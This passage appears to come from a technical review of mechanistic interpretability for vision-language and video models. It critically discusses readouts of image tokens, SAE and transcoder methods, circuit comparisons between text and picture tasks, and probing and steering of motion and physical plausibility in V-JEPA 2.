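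The comparison probably exaggerates LatentLens's lead somewhat, because its candidate phrases all come from descriptions of pictures, while the other two readouts can also return code fragments and pieces of words. Restricting all three to the same list of words would be fairer. But the choice of candidates can't explain the whole result, because LatentLens scored only 12% with the same phrases after 100 training steps, when the projector had learned almost nothing.

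GPT-5, the judge, is also lenient. Krojer and colleagues trained one projector only on questions about where an object is, with "top" or "bottom" as the answer. LatentLens then returned the same few generic words, such as "upper" and "background", yet GPT-5 accepted them for 38% of the tokens. The drop from 72% shows that readable image tokens depend on training with captions.

Even good readings are not unique. When Krojer and colleagues retrained a projector with a different random seed, only 2.5 of the top five matching words stayed the same on average, although the share of interpretable tokens barely changed. Readability is also a weak indicator of performance. Tokens in the DINOv2 models were about as readable as those in the CLIP and SigLIP models, but the DINOv2 models' captions scored 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for CLIP and SigLIP. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether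 the content they read from the tokens affects the model's answers.

### Text features that fire on pictures

A text SAE offers a more detailed readout because its features already have labels. In an early test, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues applied an SAE trained on Gemma-2B's text activations to a version of LLaVA built on Gemma-2B. They ran 100 small pictures from each of 100 categories through the LLaVA model, removed the features that appeared for more than 1,000 pictures, and listed the most frequent of those that remained.

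At layer 0, the feature labels were mostly unrelated to the pictures. For example, the top feature for dolphins concerned recipes and server deployment. At layer 10, a feature for underwater animals and marine research appeared for 88 of the 100 dolphin pictures, and at layer 12, a feature for buildings appeared for 87 of the skyscraper pictures.

One of the odd matches was a feature labelled "cloud computing and infrastructure", which appeared for 89 of the 100 pictures of clouds. The feature may respond to the word "cloud" in general, with a label that is too narrow because the text examples came from technology websites. Or the image tokens may resemble the word "cloud" closely enough to activate features for its unrelated meanings. Testing the feature on sentences about the weather would help distinguish these explanations, but editing the pictures wouldn't.

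Chen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the SAE features and reported that it nearly matched the vision encoder, which scored 0.85 on a scale that combines precision and recall. But a classifier with 16,384 inputs can score well even if the features' labels are wrong. They also compared it with a probe on the single token that marks the end of the image (0.48), but that probe had much less information to work with. A classifier on the raw activations, summed over the same image tokens as the features, would be a more informative baseline.

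### Training the projector to fit a text dictionary

Instead of hoping that image tokens fit a text SAE, engineers can train them to. VISTA, the method in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, adds a term to the projector's loss:

```
loss = language loss + average of ‖SAE(h) − h‖²
```

Here h is an image token in one of the language model's first five layers, and SAE(h) is its reconstruction by a text SAE for that layer. The encoder, the language model and the SAEs stay frozen, so the projector has to produce vectors that text features can reconstruct.

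To measure the result, the researchers took the three strongest features for a picture at each layer and asked a language model whether at least one of their labels described something visible. With DINOv2 and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, this matching rate tripled on average. It was 0.63 on ordinary pictures and 0.58 on sketches, clip art and other styles. A label counted as a match if it fit anything in the picture, so the researchers separately checked whether features activated in the right place. The patch that activated a feature most strongly lay inside the right object's bounding box 93% of the time with DINOv2, but only 20% with CLIP.

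They then tried to change what the model reports about part of a picture. For 100 photographs, they selected the patches inside an object's bounding box and either subtracted the object's text feature or added the feature for another object. A description scored 2 if the change worked and the rest stayed accurate, 1 if it worked but the description added things that weren't in the picture, and 0 if it failed. The table gives average scores with the same Gemma model for VISTA:

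| Method | Encoder | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision SAE on the whole image | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| Vision SAE on patches | CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Text features, ordinary projector | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Text features, VISTA projector | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Text features, VISTA projector | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The headline gains of 35% for removal and 47% for replacement compare VISTA on DINOv2 with vision SAEs on CLIP. When both use CLIP, the vision SAEs do much better. The table doesn't include a vision SAE on DINOv2, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the text dictionary. In 49 of the 100 removal cases, VISTA removed the object but the model's description added something false. After VISTA removed a cat from a couch, for example, the model described a person in a red scarf sitting there.

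The extra term improves some models and makes others modestly worse. Accuracy on the GQA question-answering benchmark rose from 41% to 52% with DINOv2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but fell from 50% to 44% with CLIP and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

### Already there or put there

Adding a "dog" feature to image tokens makes VISTA's language model describe a dog. VISTA's training never changed the language model, so the layers that respond to this feature must have learned to do so from text. A text model can therefore use its text features at image positions. The result may not extend to ordinary VLMs, because VISTA trained the projector to supply those features.

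The ordinary projector's results in the table seem to suggest that it doesn't, since steering with text features almost always failed. But the vectors' length could also explain the failure. The researchers used the same steering strength for both projectors, and image tokens in the models that Krojer and colleagues trained were often far longer than text tokens. Steering strong enough to change a vector of text length might barely affect one 50 times as long. VISTA's extra term penalizes squared error, so it probably also brings image tokens closer to the length of text tokens.

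Length might also help explain the paper's finding that, with ordinary projectors, image tokens fitted the text SAEs only in late layers of Gemma and never in Llama. Krojer and colleagues found particularly long image tokens in their Llama models, and a text SAE can reconstruct such a vector badly even if its direction is typical of text. LatentLens, which uses cosine similarity and so ignores length, found readable tokens from the first layer on. An easy way to test this would be to rescale an ordinary model's image tokens to the length of text tokens before applying the SAE, and to scale the steering strength to match.

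Retraining a VLM's projector with VISTA produces a different model, which may fail on different pictures. VISTA is therefore less useful to someone who has to inspect a particular VLM than to a developer who can decide in advance to build one that is easier to inspect.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, take the same approach with the logit lens. For a picture of a cat, their extra loss raises the probability of the word "cat" at patches inside the cat's bounding box and lowers it elsewhere:

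```
loss = −average over patches inside of log p(cat) − average over patches outside of log(1 − p(cat))
```

This produced much sharper maps of where the object is in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki say the logit lens often works badly on newer models because attention mixes image tokens with text and dilutes the image information. But the image usually comes before the question, and a token can attend only to earlier positions, so the question can't dilute the image tokens. The results from LatentLens suggest a simpler explanation, that the information is still there but the logit lens is a poor way to read it.

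### What training on images changes

Many VLMs also fine-tune the language model itself, which may change the features that a text SAE found. Stage-wise model diffing measures such changes by taking an SAE from before the training, continuing to train it on activations from afterwards, and comparing each feature's direction in the two versions:

```
c = cos(direction before, direction after)
```

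In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) continued training text SAEs on activations from LLaVA-More, which combines CLIP with Llama-3.1-8B, using 50,000 pictures with questions. The retrained SAEs left 3.7% of the variance in image tokens unexplained, compared with 0.5% for text tokens. SAEs trained from random weights left 5.0% unexplained, so starting from the text SAEs helped. In the early layers, the SAEs trained on image tokens had rotated so far that their features no longer corresponded to the original ones. Naghashyar and colleagues therefore compared only the SAEs trained on text tokens.

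They selected features that were among the 25% that rotated most and that were active when the input included a picture. This left about 5% of the dictionary, but that figure doesn't measure how much the model changed, because the 25% cutoff selects the same share of features however far they rotated. The rotation could also come partly from the data, since questions about pictures differ from the text on which the SAEs were first trained. Continuing to train the same SAEs on the original Llama, with the same questions but no pictures, would show how much of the rotation comes from the data.

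Within this group, they looked for features that fired more often on questions about spatial relations. They tested each one by removing its direction v from every text position and leaving the image tokens alone:

```
h̃ = h − (h·v)·v
```

Removing each of the six features with the largest effects lowered accuracy on matching spatial questions by 8 to 16 percentage points. The feature for "above" had the largest effect, at 15.5 points. Accuracy on general questions fell by less than one point, and removing random features had little effect.

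These features matter for the answers, but they may not represent what the model sees. Removing an "above" feature from the text could stop the model from understanding the word in the question. Naghashyar and colleagues guarded against this by checking that the features still fired when the prompt asked only for the positions of objects, but that prompt is also about space. A stronger test would be to remove the feature and ask the same questions about a scene described in words. If accuracy fell just as much, the feature would represent spatial language in general. The test questions also came from the examples on which each feature fired most, so the drops in accuracy are larger than they would be on a random sample.

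### Readable but unused

If an image token contains the right answer but the model gives the wrong one, the error comes from how the model uses the token. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often this happens. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. Whenever a model answered wrongly, they looked for the correct answer in its image tokens.

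Their probe, VELens, starts with the logit lens but doesn't need the right word to come first. For each patch on the object, it computes the share of competing words that rank below the correct one:

```
s = (competing words ranked below the correct word) / (all competing words)
```

Suppose the object is yellow and the logit lens ranks "green" 150th, "yellow" 400th, "red" 900th and "blue" 2,000th. "Yellow" is too low to appear in a list of the top words, but it ranks above two of the three other colors, so s is 2/3. VELens feeds the scores from all layers into a small classifier trained on attributes that people had marked as present or absent. A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. Together they scored 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. The logit lens can therefore provide useful information about image tokens even when its top words look like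 noise.

By this measure, the image tokens contained the necessary information in 84% of LLaVA's errors and 70% of Qwen's. Since the probe makes mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound by adding noise to the object in each picture:

```
share of errors with unused information ≥ 1 − (not found) / (not found after adding noise)
```

For LLaVA, the probe detected nothing in 15.6% of the errors. The published bound of 77.5% implies that it detected nothing in about 69% after noise was added, since 1 − 15.6/69.3 = 0.775. For Qwen, the bound is 61%. The calculation assumes that the probe's false-alarm rate on pictures that lack the information is no higher than its detection rate on the noisy pictures. That may not hold if the probe can predict a typical attribute from the object alone, such as yellow for a banana.

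"Unused" may also be too strong for some of these cases. A patch can support two answers, for example if a traffic light reflects the colour of a sign next to it. If the probe were also run on the model's wrong answer and both answers scored highly, the problem would be an ambiguous representation, and better use of the image tokens might not fix it.

As a causal test, Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from text tokens to the patches on the object. This corrected 25% of the errors in which the probe had found the information and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, but three quarters of the errors that should have been fixable remained. The corrections in the second group suggest that the probe had missed some information or that the intervention sometimes produced the right answer by luck. The method requires the object's location, so it can't yet correct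 a model in ordinary use.

### When the question comes first

These readings treat an image token as a description of the picture, but the token can also carry information about the question if the question comes before the picture in the prompt. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) studies question-first prompts in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, using simple pictures of coloured shapes.

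A linear probe on an object's image tokens could detect whether the question was about that object. In Qwen2.5-VL, the probe's accuracy was near chance in the early layers and highest in the middle to late layers. When the text before the image only listed the objects or was empty, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer.

To test whether the model uses this mark, Song and colleagues took an object's tokens when the question was about that object and subtracted its tokens when the question was about something else. They then added the average difference to the tokens of other objects. For example, when they asked how many green shapes a picture contained and added the vector to a blue cross, the model answered two instead of one. In Qwen2.5-VL, adding the vectors changed about 60% of answers to counting questions and nearly all answers to yes/no and spatial questions. Random vectors of the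 same length changed fewer. The vectors also worked on photographs, and most of them worked on the other kinds of question, so the mark seems to mean something general like "this is the object in question".

The question also changed how strongly the tokens represented particular attributes. A prompt about shape strengthened the direction for each object's shape, and a prompt about colour did the same for colour. In a spatial task, freezing the relevant object's tokens partway through the network made the model less confident in the correct answer, even when the freeze began in the last layers.

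A readout from one of these models is therefore incomplete without the prompt that came before the picture. A patch that reads as "red" after a question about colour may read as "square" after one about shape. The signal marking the object the question asks about may not appear in a list of words, because it describes the task, not anything visible in the patch. Comparing the same picture under two questions, as Song and colleagues did, can reveal this signal.

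## Comparing the circuits for pictures and for text

Researchers have traced circuits for many small text tasks, and a VLM can do some of the same tasks on pictures. They can therefore check whether the VLM uses the same components to count the trees in a picture as it does to count the word "tree" in a list.

### Early causal tracing

Researchers first used causal tracing to find where language models store facts. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted it to BLIP, an older VLM in which one network encodes the picture, a second reads the question while consulting the picture, and a third writes the answer. They asked about colours, which BLIP names correctly 80% of the time. They distorted all 577 patch vectors with random noise and then restored one activation at a time from the undistorted run:

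```
share restored = (p_patched − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)
```

Over 200 questions, only activations from the last layer of the question encoder and the last three layers of the answer decoder restored much of the probability of the right answer. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may process the picture and the question separately until late layers, or that the late layers may override whatever the experimenter restores earlier. BLIP's design makes the second explanation more likely, because the question encoder receives the noisy picture again at later layers.

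Lin and colleagues point out that causal tracing identifies important components one by one and doesn't by itself produce a circuit.

### One task in two forms

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared whole circuits on five tasks that a model can do from either text or a picture: counting objects, working out a sum, naming the colour of an object given its place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. They tested Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Qwen's language model trained on text alone before engineers added pictures, while Gemma's trained on both from the start.

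In the counting task, a text prompt might list "book tree book cup cup ball tree" and ask how many trees there are. For the visual version, an image generator drew the objects, and the researchers discarded pictures with the wrong number. The circuit search has four steps:

1. Pair the prompt with a random one that has a different answer, such as a list with three trees.
2. For every attention head and MLP neuron at every token position, estimate how much the lead of "2" over "3" in the model's raw scores would change if the component took its activation from the second prompt.
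3. Keep the components with the largest estimates and give all the others their activations from the second prompt.
4. Try different sizes and choose the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%.

Step 2 uses attribution patching, applied here to components instead of edges:

```
estimate = | (a′ − a) · average gradient of the lead with respect to a |
```

The size of a component's estimated effect is the change in its activation between the two prompts multiplied by the average gradient over five mixtures of the two inputs, ignoring the sign. If a neuron's activation is 2 on the first prompt and 5 on the second, and the average gradient is −0.4, the size of the estimated effect is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

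The table shows the results for counting:

| | Qwen2-7B-VL | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, text | 79.3% | 49.3% | 89.3% |
| Accuracy, pictures | 70.9% | 66.1% | 73.4% |
| Circuit size, text | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Circuit size, pictures | 8% | 20% | 20% |
| Faithfulness, text | 82.9% | 81.4% | 88.0% |
| Faithfulness, pictures | 82.0% | 82.7% | 89.7% |

Accuracy was higher for text in most tasks and models, though Pixtral counted better from pictures. Over all tasks, the average circuit contains 7% of the components for text and 15% for pictures. Nikankin and colleagues expected larger circuits for pictures because a picture has more tokens, but the sizes are percentages, and extra tokens presumably also increase the total number of components. The circuits for pictures may also be larger because two random pictures differ in much more than the number of trees, so more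 components react when one is exchanged for the other. Gradient estimates, which are used to rank the components, also worked poorly in image encoders, and a poor ranking makes a circuit larger than it needs to be.

### Different components, similar jobs

Nikankin and colleagues split each circuit by position into a data part (the list or the picture), a query part (the question) and an answer part (the last token, where the model produces its reply). They divided the number of components that the text and picture circuits share by the number in either circuit, and corrected the result for chance with random circuits of the same sizes:

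```
overlap = (IoU − IoU_random) / (1 − IoU_random)
```

Intersection over union (IoU) is the uncorrected ratio. Overlap averaged 18%. It was almost zero at data positions, 12% at query positions and 38% at the answer position. A word in a list has no matching patch in a picture, so for the data part the researchers compared only which heads and neurons took part, regardless of position. The low overlap at query positions is more surprising, since the question is nearly the same in both versions.

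The difference in circuit size lowers these figures. Gemma's counting circuits contain 5% and 20% of the components. Even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger, the IoU would be only 25% (5/20) and the corrected overlap about 22%. If the query parts differ in size to a similar degree, 12% is more than half the possible maximum. Comparing two text circuits for the same task, found with different prompts, would also show how much overlap the method can detect.

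Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the different components in the two circuits still do the same job by exchanging parts between them. For counting, for example, they replaced the query part of the text circuit with the query part of the picture circuit and measured faithfulness on lists of words. They also made the reverse exchange and averaged the two results. On their scale, 0 is the result with a random set of components of the same size and 1 is the result with the original circuit.

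Swapping the query or answer parts had little effect in any of the tasks, but swapping the data parts reduced faithfulness to that of a random set of components. The model therefore seems to have several sets of components that can process the question or produce the answer, while the components that process a list can't process a picture. The query result is only informative for tasks in which the query positions matter. When they hardly matter, a random set does almost as well as the original, so there is little difference to measure.

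### When the count leaves the picture

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) took pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of black dots and patched activations from one picture into a run of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the other. Before layer 15, patching the image tokens changed the answer. From layer 15 on, this effect fell sharply, while the effect of patching the last prompt token rose to a peak at layer 23. Patching the question made almost no difference, so the count seems to pass directly from the image tokens to the last prompt token. But the question was always the same, whereas in the tree example it also has to specify which object to count.

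Other tasks use a different route. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, ran Qwen3-VL-4B on one picture but replaced the question tokens' activations with those from a run on a different picture. When the task was to name an object, at least 97% of the answers still matched the original picture. When the task was to say where one object was relative to another, more than 90% matched the other picture, so the answer had come through the question tokens. Object naming also relied more on the question tokens when the prompt listed the possible answers.

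Salazar and colleagues also blocked the last token from attending to the picture. Accuracy hardly changed, even for naming objects, where the model normally uses that direct route, because the model could fall back on a route through the question tokens. Removing a component can therefore show what a model is able to do without it, but mislead about what the model normally does. This makes any circuit harder to interpret. A faithfulness test replaces most of the model's activations at once, so a circuit that passes may include a fallback.

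### Moving later activations to earlier layers

Since the data parts differ most, Nikankin and colleagues looked there for the cause of the accuracy gap. For each image token, they found the most similar token in the matching text at the same layer. Similarity increased with depth, but became high only after the information had moved to later positions. Their remedy, back-patching, is to run the model once, save the image tokens' activations at a late layer, and insert them at an earlier layer in a second run. The layers after that point then process the more text-like vectors again, before later positions have finished taking information from them.

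For counting in Qwen2-7B-VL, the best version moved activations from around layer 20 to around layer 15. Accuracy rose by about four points, which closed half of the gap between pictures and text. Gemma gained about three points, but its gap was 16 points. Pixtral gained about one point, although it had no gap to close. If the researchers tested all of Pixtral's 334 counting pictures, its gain amounts to four or five more correct answers.

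Over all tasks and models, accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 points, which closed about 32% of the gap. Part of this gain could be luck, because Nikankin and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and reported the best for each task. The gains of 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard benchmark, are harder to attribute to luck, though they also came from a search over settings.

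The reason back-patching works is less clear. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues applied it to text prompts, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases, so extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. But the similarity measure may be misleading about when image tokens become text-like. If image tokens resemble middle-layer text from the start, as Krojer and colleagues found, comparing them with text in the same layer would show low similarity early on because the text there is less processed, even if the image tokens barely change. Comparing image tokens at each layer with text at every layer would separate changes in the image tokens from changes in the text.

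### Tracing features through Gemma

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* builds circuits from features instead of heads and neurons. It replaces the MLPs in the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B's language model with transcoders, one per layer. Each transcoder has 163,840 features, of which 48 can be active at a time. The training data was 144,000 text passages of 2,048 tokens, 144,000 captioned ImageNet pictures and 72,000 pictures with questions. Each picture supplies 256 tokens, so image tokens made up less than a sixth of the total.

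For a given prompt, the method holds the attention patterns and the other nonlinear steps fixed, which makes the rest of the model linear. It can then calculate how much a source feature s contributes to a later target feature t:

```
contribution(s → t) = strength of s × (d_s · J · e_t)
```

The vector d_s is the direction that the source writes into the residual stream, e_t is the direction that the target reads, and J describes how the fixed model carries one to the other. If a "planet" feature fires at strength 4 and the term in brackets is 0.5, it adds 2 to the input of the "Mars" feature. The graph also contains error nodes, which hold whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce:

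```
error = MLP(x) − transcoder(x)
```

When much of a contribution comes from error nodes, the graph does not explain that part. The attention patterns are also fixed, so the graph can show what a head moved from one token to another but not why it attended there.

Features that fire on image tokens are hard to label. Gemma's vision encoder divides a picture into 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches and then pools them into 256 tokens, so each token combines about 16 patches. To guess what a token represents, the researchers multiplied the attention matrices of the encoder's last layers, keeping only the most focused heads, to produce a heat map of the patches that may have contributed to it. They report that the maps sometimes miss the relevant region. The maps also cover only the encoder, while Gemma's language model lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions, so a feature in layer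 20 may respond to something far outside the highlighted area.

People then grouped features with similar roles by hand to form the final circuit. For a picture of a sea otter, they found the features easier to interpret after adding 30 more sea otter pictures to the examples. The added pictures may help identify real sea otter features, but they could also make a feature for wet fur look like a sea otter feature.

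The main causal test used pictures of Mars and Earth with the prompt "This is the planet". Suppressing the visual features for Mars and activating those for Earth changed later features and the output to Earth. The researchers made these changes in the replacement model, where transcoders replace the MLPs, so the original Gemma might respond differently. They also judged the effects by inspection. A stronger test would make the same changes in the original model, use random features as a control, and count how often the output changes to Earth over many pictures.

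Transcoders trained on text and pictures had lower reconstruction error, measured as unexplained variance, at every layer than those trained on text alone, with the largest difference around layer 15. The paper takes this as a sign that the middle layers combine visual and verbal information. But it tested each kind of transcoder on its own kind of data, and image tokens may be easier to reconstruct. The result doesn't show how well a text transcoder would work on image tokens, which anyone hoping to reuse one needs to know.

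In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained smaller transcoders on the same model and used them to find the image patches behind a word in a caption. In their examples, removing these patches lowered the word's probability more than removing patches chosen with SAEs did. They also took measurements of the shape of the circuits behind 150 answers, such as the distance between linked tokens. A classifier that used these measurements to detect false answers scored 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. That score is too low for practical use, and they didn't compare the classifier with detectors that use the answer itself.

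### A sum and a sixth finger

An example in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* shows how much interpretation a traced circuit still needs. Gemma had to complete a simple sum, such as 1 + 2, shown in a picture. The researchers found visual features for the result, "3", in the middle layers, and suggest that the model does part of the calculation in visual form. But they also found a group of features for mathematical operations in the middle-to-upper layers, and suspect that the addition happens there. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell a feature that helps to compute a result from one that only represents it. Removing the visual "3" features before the operation features become active, and checking whether the answer changes, would help to distinguish the two.

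In the other example, Gemma said that a hand with six fingers had five. The main text attributes the error to features for hands that activate "five" and overshadow the model's visual counting features. In the appendix, the researchers report that they found no feature for six in the graph. They found a direct path from the image tokens to the answer through a feature for a hand and the number five, and they suspect that the encoder may not have represented the sixth finger well enough.

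The two explanations require different fixes. If the encoder misses the sixth finger, changing the language model won't help. A probe trained to count fingers from the encoder's output could test this. If the probe counted six, the error would have to arise after the encoder.

### What a text circuit predicts

A circuit found in text models can suggest what kind of mechanism to look for when a model processes pictures. In language models, fewer than 5% of attention heads, called retrieval heads, are mainly responsible for finding a relevant passage in a long prompt. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, found similar heads for pictures in 11 vision-language models (VLMs). They chose the 20 heads that attend most strongly to the right object while the model writes its location. Switching off these heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B reduced accuracy at locating objects to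 about 7%, compared with 86% after switching off 20 random heads. The model still wrote valid coordinates, but for the wrong place.

Switching off the retrieval heads known from text did much less damage, so the exact heads don't carry over from text to pictures. The heads that Park and colleagues found do carry over between VLMs built on the same language model. When they switched off heads in one such model at the positions they had found in another, accuracy collapsed there too. These heads may have served a related function in the original text model before training on pictures, which would be worth testing.

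*MultAttnAttrib* (2026) reports a similar split within one model, Qwen3-VL-30B. The heads that matter most for finding evidence in a document's text are mostly different from those that matter most for its images, and one of the best text heads was the worst image head. With four heads in each set, the two sets shared one head, an overlap of 0.143. The overlap rose to 0.379 as the comparison included more heads, but some of that increase is expected by chance because larger sets drawn from the same 1,536 heads overlap more.

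*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) found a much higher overlap, with 74.5% of the neurons active on reasoning tasks common to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the text model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But the two models come from the same family, and a neuron can be active without affecting the answer. A text circuit is thus most likely to be reusable at the answer position, which the swap test can check. Researchers need to search again for the part that processes the data, using pictures and the type of prompt the model will receive in use.

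A model with a circuit for counting words may not be able to count as far in pictures. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLM to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 black stones on a Go board. It counted perfectly within both ranges. With 50 stones, its accuracy fell to zero, although it could give that number when counting text.

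A probe on the vision encoder still detected every stone, but it checked each position separately and the researchers added up the results, so this doesn't show that the encoder had counted them. Another test gives better evidence that the model had some information about the number. When it judged whether a board and a text contained the same number of items, it was right more than 70% of the time for 50 to 99 stones, where guessing would give 50%. The model could partly compare quantities that it could not name, so its ability to count in text had not become a general ability to count.

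## Probing and steering video models

Interpreting a video model means finding out how it represents change over time, such as the direction a ball is rolling, which a single picture doesn't show. Most of the evidence so far comes from probes.

### One vector per clip or many

V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, splits a 16-frame clip into 8 time steps of two frames each, with 196 patches per step, or 1,568 space-time patches in total. Each patch is represented by 1,024 numbers, so a clip yields about 1.6 million, and a probe with that many inputs can memorize a few hundred labelled clips. The usual remedy is pooling, which averages all the patch vectors into one.

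Pooling averages away where and when something happened, though it can preserve the order of events because attention has already moved information between frames. Averaging only within each time step keeps the timing but still loses the location. An attentive probe, a small transformer that reads all the tokens and learns which ones to compare, avoids this averaging. But it can compute motion that the video model never did, so its success is weaker evidence that the model represents motion.

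Tjitrahardja (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, measured how much pooling over time lowers a probe's score. The task was to detect whether an object changes state in an eight-second clip from a head-worn camera. A linear probe on V-JEPA 2 scored 0.62 with one average for the whole clip and 0.70 with 32 separate time steps, where 0.5 is chance.

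### A transition a third of the way through

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probes every layer of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE-v2, an encoder which learns by filling in missing pixels. The main test uses IntPhys, a set of matched pairs of simulated videos. Each pair has one physically possible video and one impossible one, in which, for example, an object vanishes or a cube turns into a cone. The two videos diverge at a single frame, so colour and texture do little to distinguish them.

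In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, linear probes on pooled activations were close to 50% accurate in the early layers and rose to 85–95% about a third of the way through the network. Accuracy peaked in the middle third and then fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 had a similar transition, but the smaller versions did not show it reliably. Accuracy also jumped at that depth for a probe that detects shuffled frames, but not for probes that count objects, classify ImageNet pictures or name actions, so the transition seems to concern events that unfold over time. Training dictionaries on a late layer, as is common for image encoders, could miss the layers where this information is easiest to read.

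To find out which aspects of motion appear at the transition, the researchers simulated a ball rolling in eight directions at seven speeds. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from the transition onwards. Speed may be readable so early because each token covers two frames, so the first layer can already register how far something moved between them.

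Early layers contain partial information about the direction of motion, but it is tied to particular places in the frame, and a probe trained on one half of the frame fails on the other. In the 24-layer V-JEPA 2, this changes sharply between layers 7 and 8. After that, a probe can read the direction from a single patch, and probes transfer between halves of the frame.

### Direction and plausibility

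Direction and physical plausibility become readable at the same depth, but Joseph and colleagues found that the two kinds of probe use nearly orthogonal sets of dimensions, with average angles of about 69–75°. Only 7–13% of the plausibility subspace lay within the direction subspace, which is what chance predicts. At layer 8, for example, the direction subspace has 136 of the model's 1,024 dimensions, so it should contain an average of 13.3% of a random subspace, and it contained 12.9% of the plausibility subspace. The overlap therefore gives no evidence that the model uses one property to judge the other.

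The angles don't rule out that the model reuses direction to judge plausibility, though Joseph and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. A ball that suddenly reverses is implausible because its direction changed, and detecting that change requires comparing two directions. The model could make that comparison and write the result into new dimensions orthogonal to the ones that encode direction. A causal test would remove the direction subspace at layer 8 and check whether plausibility becomes harder to read in later layers.

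They did run a causal test on attention. In the layers around the transition, some heads attend mainly to nearby patches and frames. The researchers stopped tokens in these layers from attending to their neighbours and gave the lost attention to the remaining tokens:

| Attention removed | Direction (R²) | Plausibility | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
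| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Both of these | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |

Masking local attention impairs both physical tasks but barely affects still-image classification until the masks become very large. The paper attributes both abilities to one mechanism on this basis, but the table also contains evidence against that, because the two tasks fail under different masks. Removing attention within three time steps reduces accuracy on the plausibility task to chance but leaves direction readable. Removing nearby attention in both space and time destroys the direction signal but leaves plausibility accuracy above chance. Applying the same masks in layers far from the transition would show how much of the damage is specific to the layers near it.

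### Why no vector means "turn right"

Many neurons in the MLPs near the transition respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and their preferred directions cover the full circle. The simplest code with this shape stores an angle θ as two numbers, (cos θ, sin θ). The table shows what happens when ordinary steering adds the vector (1, 0) to each code, and what a true right turn of 90° would require:

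| Direction | Code | After adding (1, 0) | New direction | After a right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 0° | 270° |
| 90° | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 45° | 0° |
| 180° | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | none | 90° |
| 270° | (0, −1) | (1, −1) | 315° | 180° |

Adding the vector changes a direction of 90° to 45°, leaves 0° unchanged and cancels 180°. A longer vector would push every direction towards 0°, but no single vector turns them all by the same angle. A right turn has to rotate the encoded direction, replacing (x, y) with (y, −x), so the change depends on the ball's original direction.

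V-JEPA 2 is harder to steer than this example, because changing one such circle has little effect. Joseph and colleagues trained a probe for the sine and cosine of the direction, removed the two dimensions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until the probes failed. Direction took up about 40–50 dimensions at the transition and up to 80 near the output. The count depends on the probe, because any signal that one probe misses is left for the next to detect.

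To steer a clip, they set its activation in these dimensions so that all the probes would read 90°, and left the other dimensions unchanged. They then checked the result with a separate probe trained on other clips. Before steering, this probe's average error relative to the target was 82.9°. The error stayed above 50° when they steered with one to five pairs of dimensions, and fell to 11.9° with 20 pairs.

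The separate probe is a good safeguard against steering that works only on the probes used to design it. But it reads the same layer that the researchers changed, so the result doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 would predict a ball moving in the new direction. The paper contrasts direction with refusal, which a single vector can control in language models. However, refusal is closer to an on-off property, and language models also represent some concepts, such as the days of the week, along curves. Steering a circular concept in both kinds of model would be a fairer comparison.

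### Steering plausibility with one vector

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, reports that a single vector can control physical plausibility in VideoMAE-base, a 12-layer encoder. The vector v is the unit-length weight vector of a linear probe that separates possible from impossible IntPhys videos. Adding 5v to every token raised the probe's estimated probability of "impossible" to 1, and subtracting 5v lowered it to 0.

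This result follows from the arithmetic. If f is the pooled activation, the probe's score is w·f + b, and adding α·v to every token changes it to

```
w·(f + α·v) + b = (w·f + b) + α·‖w‖
```

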